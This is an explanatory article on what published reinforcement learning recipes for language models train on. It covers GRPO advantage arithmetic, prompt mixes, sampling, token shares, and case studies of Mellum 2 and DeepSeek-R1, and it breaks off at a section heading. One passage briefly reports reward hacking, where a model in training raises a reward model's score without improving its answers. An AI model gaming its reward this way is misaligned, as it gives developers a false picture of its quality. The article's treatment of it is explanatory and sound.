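# What Published Reinforcement Learning Recipes Train On: Math, Code, Agent Tasks, Chat and Safety

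## What a reinforcement learning recipe contains

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behavior more likely. Since late 2024, developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, have relied on this method to produce models that reason at length before answering, and then agents that use software tools to carry out a job. The task mix is the set of tasks a developer chooses for training, along with their proportions. Each entry is a prompt, which is one question or job for the model to attempt. Several developers have published at least part of their mix.

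A recipe also covers the model's state before reinforcement learning begins, where the scores come from, and how they are used to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

### From raw text to a chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 14.8 trillion training tokens for the base model of its reasoning system. A model at this stage can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida,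 an executive order and other unrelated web text. Tülu 3, a fully trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. People used to write most of these examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 10,000, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. Much of a modern chat model's manner is therefore learned from human text only indirectly, through other models that learned from people. Pretraining text is no longer purely human either. DeepSeek-AI says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

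Some developers then add direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. The model generates no new responses during this stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a large model's answer as the better response in each pair and a much smaller model's answer as the worse one. More SFT on the large model's answers made their own model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it, so DPO can improve more than style.

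Reinforcement learning usually comes last, though the order varies. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT. DeepSeek-R1 had two rounds each of SFT and reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that by 2026 some developers were making specialists, copies of a model each trained mainly on one domain, and combining them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model generates its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

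Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert reports that this share has grown quickly since then.

### One update on one math problem

Many of the published recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs less memory. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another.

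Take a prompt that Lambert uses as an example: find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The answer is 77. Suppose the model generates 16 rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt with all its reasoning and any tool calls. These 16 form a group. A program reads the final answer from each. Four rollouts end in 77 and receive a reward of 1; the other twelve receive 0. GRPO then gives every rollout an advantage, a measure of how far it beat its own group:

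advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives the formula for the standard deviation that divides by the group size. Here the result is √[(4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²) / 16] = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero over the group.

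Every token in a rollout then carries that rollout's advantage. The update makes all the tokens of the four correct attempts more likely and all the tokens of the twelve failures less likely. A sound step inside a failed attempt gets no separate credit. For each token the procedure tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β × KL

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip limits how much a single batch can move the model: with ε at 0.2, a token from a correct rollout earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets its strength. A training step is one update of the weights from a batch of such rollouts. DeepSeek-R1's batches held 32 questions with 16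 rollouts each, or 512 in all.

The KL penalty is the only term in the formula that directly resists drift from earlier behavior, and in practice it is weak or missing. *DeepSeek-R1* sets the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001 and replaces the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty only limits drift from a recent version of the model. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty and saw no instability or over-optimization as a result. The penalty can therefore explain little of whatever earlier behavior survives such runs.

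If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. GRPO can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. DeepSeek-AI similarly says that pretraining on mathematics and code let its base model produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The model trains on its own writing, which still contains whatever it took from human text.

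Ettinger and colleagues discard groups with identical rewards. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, which turns the advantages in the worked example into +0.75 and −0.25. They leave it out because it inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, where nearly all rollouts get the same reward. A lone correct rollout among 16 gets about +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it, while correct rollouts in an evenly split group get +1 with it and +0.5 without. Lambert notes a drawback to omitting the division, since a rare success on a very hard problem may be the most useful thing in the batch. Two developers with identical prompt lists can therefore give those prompts different weight.

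### Where the reward comes from

The prime-number problem has one correct answer, and a few lines of code can check it. A program that scores rollouts by rule is called a verifier. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR can only use tasks that a rule can score, which limits the task mix. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was hard to determine, and its science questions are all multiple choice.

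Developers can use a reward model for tasks that no rule can grade, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost in economics. A reward model is a language model trained to score a response's quality with a single number, usually from pairs of responses with the preferred one marked. The labels can also concern safety. For example, one of DeepSeek-AI's two reward models learned from responses marked safe or unsafe. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and a model in training can find ways to raise it without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this as a reason to use no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, and warns that the risk grows the longer training against such a model continues.

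A judge model is a language model with written instructions for grading. Ettinger and colleagues use one to score chat responses between 0 and 1, with or without a reference answer. The instructions can also include a rubric for the particular prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric calls for exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and for a response that conveys intrigue. A verifier could come close to checking the number of artifacts, but not whether the response conveys intrigue.

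Opinions differ on how well judges score responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) argues for training a judge that reasons before it scores, because ordinary reward models lack deeper reasoning and rule-based verifiers lack flexibility. Lambert reports that judges have tended to trail conventional reward models on tests of scoring accuracy. For the make-up of a task mix, accuracy matters less than which prompts can be scored, and reward models and judges are the main way to include open-ended prompts, which have no single correct answer, in reinforcement learning.

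### Single-turn prompts and agent tasks

Everything so far has involved a single turn, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. Its response doesn't affect the next prompt. An agent task runs over several turns. Suppose a user asks the model to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another directory and put each paper's date in its file name. The model has to list the files, open some of them, and rename and move the papers. Each time it writes a tool call, outside software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. In the basic setup that Lambert describes, the model gets one reward at the end of the whole sequence.

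The environment is the software in which this happens, including its tools, changing state and scoring. Developers typically exclude the tools' output from the training loss, so the model learns from the calls it wrote and not from the text the tools returned. A prompt count is a poor description of agent training, because two recipes could each list 10,000 agent tasks and differ completely in what the model can interact with, how many turns it gets, and what counts as completing the task.

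### What a complete recipe would disclose

Working out what a model practiced during reinforcement learning takes more than a list of subjects.

| Item | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Stages and their order | What behavior reinforcement learning started from, and what training came after it |
| Domains | Which kinds of task the model practiced |
| Prompts per domain | How large and varied each part of the set was |
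| Sampling ratios | How often training drew on each domain, whatever its size |
| Steps, prompts per step, rollouts per prompt | How many attempts the model made in total |
| Epochs | How many times training went through the whole set |
| Response lengths by domain | How much generated text each domain contributed |
| Reward type by domain | Whether a rule, a reward model or a judge set the target |
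| Environments | What the agent tasks let the model do, and how they scored it |

Readers can check some of these figures against one another. The number of epochs, or passes over the data, should equal the number of steps times the prompts per step, divided by the number of prompts in the set, provided that training samples prompts evenly and discards none. Lambert puts SFT at one or two epochs, while RLVR on a handful of problems can run for hundreds or thousands. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had a large set, trained for 1.6 epochs.

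Few developers publish every part of their recipe. Lambert observes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Even models with downloadable weights often come without their training data, as with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in Lambert's survey of 2025 releases. Ettinger and colleagues disclosed the most, publishing the prompts, code, intermediate models and training logs for Olmo 3. DeepSeek-AI published prompt counts by domain, step counts and reward types, but not the data.

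### What happens to everything else

Verifiers are easy to run and hard to fool, so task mixes lean toward mathematics, code and tool use. People also ask chat models about quarrels, grief and whether to report a friend. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning among the tasks that have no ground truth for a program to check, and describes reward design for them as substantially harder. How a model handles such requests comes mostly from pretraining and SFT, unless the developer has built a reward for them. If reinforcement learning is mostly on math, code and tools, what happens to the behavior that the model learned from human text?

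A model's character could survive reinforcement learning largely intact. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as fairly targeted and tending to leave a model's general capabilities alone, citing Tülu 3, which kept its performance across a broad set of tests. But those tests measure capabilities, and a model could keep all of them while its tone, candor or moral judgment changed.

There are also reasons to expect a shift. The updates change the same weights that produce advice and conversation, and nothing in the GRPO formula limits their effect to mathematics. After training on reasoning tasks alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning, was hard to read, and performed poorly at writing and open-domain questions. However, it had never gone through SFT, so it may never have learned to respond like a chat model. To tell whether training removed an ability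 or the model never had it, one would have to compare behavior that the task mix did not reward in the same model before and after training.

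## How a list of prompts becomes a share of training

How far a reinforcement learning run could change a model's advice or conversation depends partly on how much of the run went to math, code and everything else. Developers who publish anything about this split usually publish a table of prompt counts. But a domain's share of the listed prompts can differ widely from its share of draws, which is its fraction of the prompts sampled during training. Its share of tokens, which is its fraction of the generated text that enters the training loss, can be different again. In one run that researchers measured, a domain with 20% of the prompts supplied 1% of the tokens.

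### From the list to the draws

The simplest way to sample is to pool all the prompts and shuffle them, so that each domain's share of draws equals its share of the prompts. Many developers set a sampling ratio instead. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) draws from each task with equal probability, because pooling would have favored the largest datasets. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 recipes fix the ratios within each batch. Under a fixed ratio, the number of prompts in a domain only determines how often each one repeats. If training draws equally from a domain with 1,000 prompts and one with 50,000, each prompt in the smaller domain comes up 50 times as often.

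The number of steps multiplied by the prompts per step gives the total number of draws. This total doesn't affect the shares as long as the mixing ratio stays constant, but it determines how much of the list is used in training. If a run stops before one epoch, some prompts on the published list are never used, and the order determines which ones. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized model, describes a run that moves from easier to harder prompts and uses a two-level sampling scheme to keep the domains in balance.

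Many developers also filter prompts for difficulty before the run starts. They let the model attempt each prompt several times and drop the ones it always solves, and sometimes the ones it never solves. A domain that the model already handles well can lose most of its prompts this way. Its share of training then shrinks if prompts are drawn from one shuffled pool, but if the ratio between domains is fixed, its share stays the same and the remaining prompts repeat more often. A published prompt count may describe the list before or after this filter.

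Filtering can continue during the run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed any math prompt once the model's pass rate on it reached 0.9, and this raised the performance at which training leveled off. In a mixed run with a shuffled pool, the same rule would remove more prompts from easy domains than from hard ones, so the easy domains' share of training would shrink from one epoch to the next without anyone changing a ratio.

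### Groups with equal rewards

A group of rollouts whose rewards are all equal gives GRPO no learning signal. On a task graded right or wrong, with 16 rollouts per prompt, a model that solves the prompt with probability p gets 16 equal rewards with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 1 in 33,000 when p is 50%, 19% when p is 10% or 90%, and 85% when p is 1% or 99%. A domain where most prompts are very easy or very hard for the model therefore loses much of its weight in training.

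Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Multi-Task GRPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on a mix of three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers; Zebra, a logic puzzle about who has which property; and ARC, where the model must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC prompts produced equal-reward groups much more often than Zebra prompts did, so ARC made up a smaller share of the filtered batches than the sampling weights specified.

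The skew is the same whether or not the developer removes these groups, because they contribute nothing to the gradient. Removing them changes only what the loss is averaged over, but Khatri and colleagues got better final performance by leaving them out of the average.

The type of reward also affects how many groups pass the filter. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a three-domain mix and scored math answers 0 or 1, instruction following by the fraction of constraints met, and chat by a reward model's score. Sixteen right-or-wrong scores can easily all be the same, but sixteen decimal scores from a reward model or a judge almost never are, so nearly every chat group passes. A judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 5 would produce an intermediate number of ties.

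How much a group that passes the filter affects the model depends on whether the developer divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a judge scores half the responses in a chat group 0.70 and the other half 0.72. With the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a math group where half the answers are right. A difference that may be only noise in the judge's scoring then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. Without the division, the chat advantages are ±0.01 and the math advantages ±0.5, so the chat group stays in the batch but barely changes the model.

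### Refilling the batch

Removing the equal-reward groups leaves the batch smaller than planned. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full again, a method called dynamic sampling. This was the last of the changes it added to GRPO one at a time, and it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition math exam, from 42 to 50 points. Ettinger and colleagues similarly fill batches for Olmo 3 by continuously pulling finished groups from a queue, and they found that full batches made the training loss much less erratic.

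Refilling a batch requires extra rollouts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to 3 to 9 times as many samples as a batch needed. Extra rollouts are needed because a model that solves a prompt with probability p takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 rollouts on average to get at least one success and one failure. For a hard prompt with a 10% success rate, this comes to about 10.1, the figure given in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That paper also notes that published step counts under dynamic sampling usually refer to weight updates, and that there can be, for example, five times as many sampling rounds. In such a run, the model has attempted five times as many prompts as the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

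Refilling the batch also fails to restore the intended mix. If new prompts come from the same sampler, they pass the filter at the same rates as the old ones, so the full batch is as skewed as the short one. The mix also shifts within each domain, since prompts of middling difficulty survive most often. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for discarding hard prompts, which may be the ones a model can learn most from.

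Ramesh and colleagues correct the skew between tasks with a ratio-preserving sampler. It sets a quota of usable groups for each task and keeps sampling until every quota is full or a generation limit is reached. To save rounds, it also oversamples the tasks that lose the most groups. If three quarters of a task's groups usually have equal rewards, the sampler draws about four times as many groups for that task, up to a cap. The full method improved accuracy on the weakest task by 16 to 28 percentage points over plain GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO. Only part of this gain comes from the sampler, because the full method also shifts sampling toward weak tasks as training goes on.

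### Response length and how the loss is averaged

Responses in the surviving groups vary widely in length. A math solution with its reasoning may run to 10,000 tokens, while an answer to a simple instruction may take a few hundred. Whether length affects a domain's weight depends on how the developer averages the loss.

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over responses, so short and long responses have equal weight. DAPO argues that this gives each token in a long response less weight, so the model learns too little from good long reasoning and is penalized too lightly for long stretches of gibberish. DAPO instead divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens across all responses.

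Whether response length affects a domain's share of training depends on which tokens the loss is divided by. Khatri and colleagues distinguish averaging per response, per prompt and per token across the whole batch, and they class DAPO as per prompt. DAPO's published formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group of responses, so a long response outweighs a short one to the same prompt, but every prompt has the same total weight. Length therefore doesn't affect how much weight each domain gets. It does when the developer divides by all the tokens in the mixed batch, as *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does in a run on math, code, science, tool use and safety. People call both versions "token-level loss", so readers need the formula or the code to tell which one a recipe used. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, per-prompt averaging gave the best final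 performance.

### The formula and an invented example

With a loss averaged over all the tokens in the batch, the share of tokens for a domain d is

share_d = (q_d × s_d × L_d) ÷ Σ_j (q_j × s_j × L_j)

Here q_d is the probability that a sampled prompt comes from domain d, s_d is the fraction of its groups with unequal rewards, and L_d is the mean response length in those groups. The sum in the denominator runs over all domains. The formula assumes the same number of rollouts for every prompt, and L_d excludes tool output. If the developer averages per response or per prompt, L_d drops out. If a ratio-preserving sampler keeps the surviving groups at the intended proportions, s_d drops out.

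In a hypothetical example, a developer lists 40,000 math prompts and 10,000 chat prompts, and offline filtering removes half of the math prompts. Training runs for 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, half math and half chat, and 16 rollouts per prompt. Half of the math groups have unequal rewards and are kept. A reward model scores the chat responses, and all the chat groups are kept.

| Invented example | Math | Chat | Chat's share |
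|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the published list | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Prompts after offline filtering | 20,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Draws during training | 32,000 | 32,000 | 50% |
| Groups with unequal rewards | 16,000 | 32,000 | 67% |
| Mean response length in tokens | 10,000 | 500 | n/a |
| Tokens in the loss | 2.56 billion | 0.256 billion | 9% |

Chat makes up a fifth of the list, but its weight in training is 67% if the developer averages per response and 9% if they average over all tokens. The run also goes through the chat prompts 3.2 times and the math prompts 1.6 times. The published list would show neither the weight nor the number of passes.

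### A run with measured shares

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured each domain's share of tokens over a whole run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, code and instruction following by on-policy distillation, with a separate specialist teacher for each domain. Because a teacher scores every token in this method, no groups are lost to equal rewards, so their formula for token share is the one above without s.

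| Domain | Share of prompts | Mean response length | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 39.8% | about 10,500 tokens | 49.7% |
| Code | 39.8% | about 10,500 tokens | 49.3% |
| Instruction following | 20.3% | 409 tokens | 0.99% |

The formula reproduces the last row almost exactly, since 20.3 × 409 is 1% of the total. The researchers caused part of the gap by capping instruction-following responses at about 2,000 tokens and the others at 16,000.

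The small share hurt instruction following, where the combined model scored 6.2 points lower than a model distilled from the instruction-following teacher alone. The drop in math was 1.9 points. Gao and colleagues first suspected that the teachers were giving the model conflicting training signals, but the teachers disagreed strongly on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the tokens with the most disagreement made the results worse. When they instead weighted the loss so that each domain had a third of the total, the average score rose by 1.2 points, almost all of it from instruction following. Sampling more of the short prompts would have been impractical, because reaching a third of the tokens that way would have taken about 34 times as many prompts and crowded out most of the math and code.

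Other developers also set the shares directly. *RM-OPD* (2026), on training judge models, multiplies each domain's average loss by a chosen coefficient, because equal prompt quotas had not guaranteed equal token shares. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, averages the loss over each response, then over each domain, then over the domains present in the batch, so that neither length nor sampling frequency gives a domain extra weight. All three recipes use distillation, where a developer has to state such weights, whereas a report on ordinary mixed reinforcement learning can leave them implicit.

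### Why equal shares can still have unequal effects

Token share measures how much text from a domain enters the loss, but not how strongly that text pushes the model. Wu and colleagues measured that push, the gradient, for each task in GRPO runs on three small models. Although they sampled the tasks equally, the squared size of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for competition-style math. In a second, all-math mix, the squared size for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder problems. A 33-fold difference in squared size is about a 5.7-fold difference in size, as if arithmetic had trained at 5.7 times the learning rate.

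The model did not learn faster on the tasks with these large gradients. Code had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved little after early training. Response length, average reward and the size of the advantages did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. When Wu and colleagues sampled more from the tasks with large gradients, average accuracy fell in most of their comparisons. They could not identify the cause of the imbalance, so nobody can yet correct a published mix for it.

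A domain's share of the update can also change during a run. Gao and colleagues equalized the domains' token shares, then estimated each domain's share of the total update from the strength of the teacher's signal per token. Instruction following started at 49% and fell to about 9% within 25 steps, because the model quickly closed most of the gap to the instruction-following teacher.

Prompts also differ in how much they add. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared two agent runs that used the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation but divided them differently among tasks, environments and repeated rollouts. The runs' success rates differed by 14 percentage points. A token share is therefore best read as a rough measure of exposure. It can show that a domain was almost absent from training, but not that a domain with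 a large share changed the model most. Consistent with this, when Cai and colleagues raised the proportion of math from 10% to 90% in a mix with chat, math scores rose steadily, but chat scores had no simple relationship to the proportion of chat.

### Mellum 2: two lists that training never finished

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work through part of this calculation for a released model. Mellum 2 is an open-weight coding model from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. Its Instruct version answers directly, and its Thinking version reasons first. Each version had its own reinforcement learning run with its own list of prompts.

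| Domain | Instruct prompts | Thinking prompts | Instruct share | Thinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 60,000 | 72,000 | 23% | 28% |
| Code | 57,500 | 57,500 | 22% | 22% |
| Instruction following | 49,500 | 53,500 | 19% | 21% |
| Agentic tool use | 36,000 | 31,000 | 14% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 35,000 | 35,000 | 13% | 13% |
| Knowledge | 22,500 | 10,000 | 9% | 4% |
| Total | 260,500 | 259,000 | 100% | 100% |

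The reasoning domain contains computer-generated puzzles, and the knowledge domain contains multiple-choice questions. JetBrains kept the knowledge domain small because it had seen that too many such questions can hurt instruction following. Neither list has a domain for open-ended chat or safety, and the Instruct model's rate of harmful responses on one safety test rose during this stage.

Both runs used 256 prompts per step. The Instruct run lasted 500 steps:

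500 × 256 = 128,000 prompts, and 128,000 ÷ 260,500 ≈ 0.49 epochs

The Thinking run lasted 100:

100 × 256 = 25,600 prompts, and 25,600 ÷ 259,000 ≈ 0.10 epochs

If the sampler drew prompts evenly and without repeats, the Instruct model trained on about half of its prompt list and the Thinking model on about a tenth.

Two details change these figures somewhat. First, JetBrains oversampled by about 1.5 times and then discarded groups with equal rewards. If that means 384 prompts for every 256 in the batch, the models attempted about 74% and 15% of their lists, including prompts that contributed nothing to training. This margin fills a batch only if at least two thirds of the groups survive. Second, JetBrains counts one dataset, of math problems that the model solves by writing and running Python, under both code and math. The rows of the table add up exactly to the totals, so the totals appear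 to include this dataset twice. If so, the true lists are shorter, and the runs covered a little more of them. With a hypothetical 20,000 prompts in this dataset, the Instruct run would have covered 53% of its list instead of 49%. Adding the code and math rows also overstates their combined share.

Converting draws to tokens requires each domain's survival rate and response length, which the table doesn't give, but the rest of the recipe shows the direction of some corrections. The loss is averaged over all the tokens in the batch, so domains with long responses gain weight. On JetBrains's own coding tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so ties should be rarer there than on math problems with a single correct answer. The Instruct run also reduced the reward for correct responses that used words such as "wait" and "hmm", to stop the model from reasoning at length in its answers.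 If the filter ran after this penalty, a group could survive even when every answer in it was right.

The Thinking list has 12,000 more math prompts than the Instruct list. But with even sampling and equal survival rates, the Thinking model would have trained on only about 7,100 math prompts and the Instruct model on about 29,500. The Thinking model would have trained on about 1,000 of the 10,000 knowledge questions on its list.

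## Reasoning first, chat in the last steps: DeepSeek-R1

JetBrains stopped training Mellum 2 long before either version had worked through its list of prompts. DeepSeek-AI similarly limited its use of one domain when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Nearly half of the prompts on its list are general requests, such as creative writing and role-play, but the company used them only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. It also published test scores from each stage, which show how chat scores changed while the model trained on reasoning alone.

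### The prompt list

*DeepSeek-R1* divides the reinforcement learning prompts into five domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Share | Type of question | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | 18% | Exam and competition problems | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | 12% | Programming contest problems and bug fixes | Tests |
| STEM | 22,000 | 15% | Multiple-choice science questions | Match with the correct option |
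| Logic | 15,000 | 10% | Puzzles, with an option or number as the answer | Automatic check of the answer |
| General | 66,000 | 45% | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Two reward models |
| Total | 146,000 | 100% | | |

All the questions are in Chinese or English. The math problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads, and their answers are numbers, expressions or equations, never proofs. For contest problems in the code domain, the model must write a complete program that passes hidden tests of correctness and speed. The bug-fixing problems come from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Chemistry makes up 47% of the STEM questions and biology 31%. The logic domain mixes brain teasers from the web with computer-generated puzzles, such as breaking a cipher. None of the domains contains agent tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, though later DeepSeek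 models could.

The sizes of two domains are uncertain. The code row lists 17,000 prompts for contest problems and bug fixes together, but the accompanying description lists 17,000 contest problems "along with 8k bug fixing problems". Similarly, the general row lists 66,000 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness together, but the description lists 66,000 for helpfulness alone and another 12,000 for harmlessness. Depending on which figure is right for each domain, the full list holds between 146,000 and 166,000 prompts, and the general share is between 43% and 49%. Harmlessness prompts make up 7% or 8% of the list in every case.

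It is also possible that the general row mistakenly lists the reward model's training data. It gives the output type as "ranked responses", which a reward model learns from, whereas a model in reinforcement learning writes a response. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, the same number as the general prompts. However, the company may have used one set of prompts for both.

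The full dataset would settle these questions, but DeepSeek-AI has released only samples, according to the data statement in the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, had already reported that many critical details were undisclosed. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the Nature version, also criticizes the disclosure of the training data as opaque.

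### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and a pool that doesn't add up

DeepSeek-AI first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's writing style also changed, although no reward targeted this. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found them five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Training for correct answers can therefore change a model's style too, at least in its reasoning.

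The reported length of the run does not fit the published list. DeepSeek-AI equates the 10,400 steps with 1.6 epochs:

10,400 × 32 = 332,800 questions drawn, and 332,800 ÷ 1.6 = 208,000 questions in the pool

The four reasoning domains contain only 80,000 prompts, or 88,000 if that total excludes the bug-fixing prompts. With 80,000, the run would have lasted about 4.2 epochs. Adding the general prompts, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not use, would still leave the pool too small. If DeepSeek-AI had discarded groups with equal rewards, the run would have drawn even more questions, and the gap would be wider. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have trained on a larger pool than the table lists, or DeepSeek-AI may have counted epochs differently. Until DeepSeek-AI explains the difference, the table is a safer guide to the kinds of task DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on than to how often the run repeated each question.

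### The cold start and the first reinforcement learning stage

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI returned to the same base model and began with a "cold start", a short round of SFT on thousands of examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated the original solutions, and the company kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results.

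The rewritten reasoning is in the first person. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write "I" while solving a problem, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-AI says it chose this style mainly for the product, because users find such reasoning more engaging, and cautions that it may lead to unwarranted trust. The humanlike style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning therefore comes partly from these annotators, and readers cannot assume it survived from pretraining.

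The first reinforcement learning stage used only prompts whose answers a rule could score, in batches of the same size. DeepSeek-AI added a language consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable, left math scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

The language reward can also produce a learning signal from a group of 16 correct answers, which would normally produce none. If one answer contains a few words in the wrong language, its reward is slightly lower than the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about −3.87, the same as a lone wrong answer among 16 would get. A small reward for style can therefore have a large effect on questions the model already answers correctly.

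The training objective did little to keep the model close to its earlier behavior. The KL penalty was weak, and DeepSeek-AI set the clip parameter ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. At that setting, a token from a successful rollout can become 11 times as likely before the clip takes effect. The clip never affects tokens from failed rollouts, because its lower limit is below zero and a ratio of probabilities is never negative. The company reports that lower values of ε cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance.

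DeepSeek-AI does not give the number of steps in this stage, but its reported training times allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours, and DeepSeek-R1's training took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs. At the same average pace, 80 hours would cover about 4,200 steps. The second reinforcement learning stage had 1,700 steps, which would leave about 2,500 for the first. The true number could be quite different, because the pace depends on how long the responses are.

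### A second round of SFT, from the base model again

DeepSeek-AI used the model from the first reinforcement learning stage to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct answers. It added about 200,000 other examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. Many of these were reused from the training of DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model.

| Domain | SFT examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
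|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| STEM | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

For some of the general examples, DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning to go before the answer. DeepSeek-AI wanted this reasoning to start from the user's situation, including needs the user had not stated, and human annotators checked the results. The SFT data therefore includes explicit examples of how to think about a person's request, which the math and code rewards could not provide. Most of the examples have only one turn, and DeepSeek-AI warns that this may limit the model in longer conversations.

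DeepSeek's training settings list the base model as the starting point for both rounds of SFT, so the released model did not inherit weights from the first reinforcement learning stage. It learned from that stage only by imitating text the earlier model wrote. The second stage, about a sixth as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, was the only reinforcement learning applied directly to the released model's weights. The released model is therefore a poor test of whether chat behavior can survive thousands of steps of reasoning training.

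### The last 400 steps

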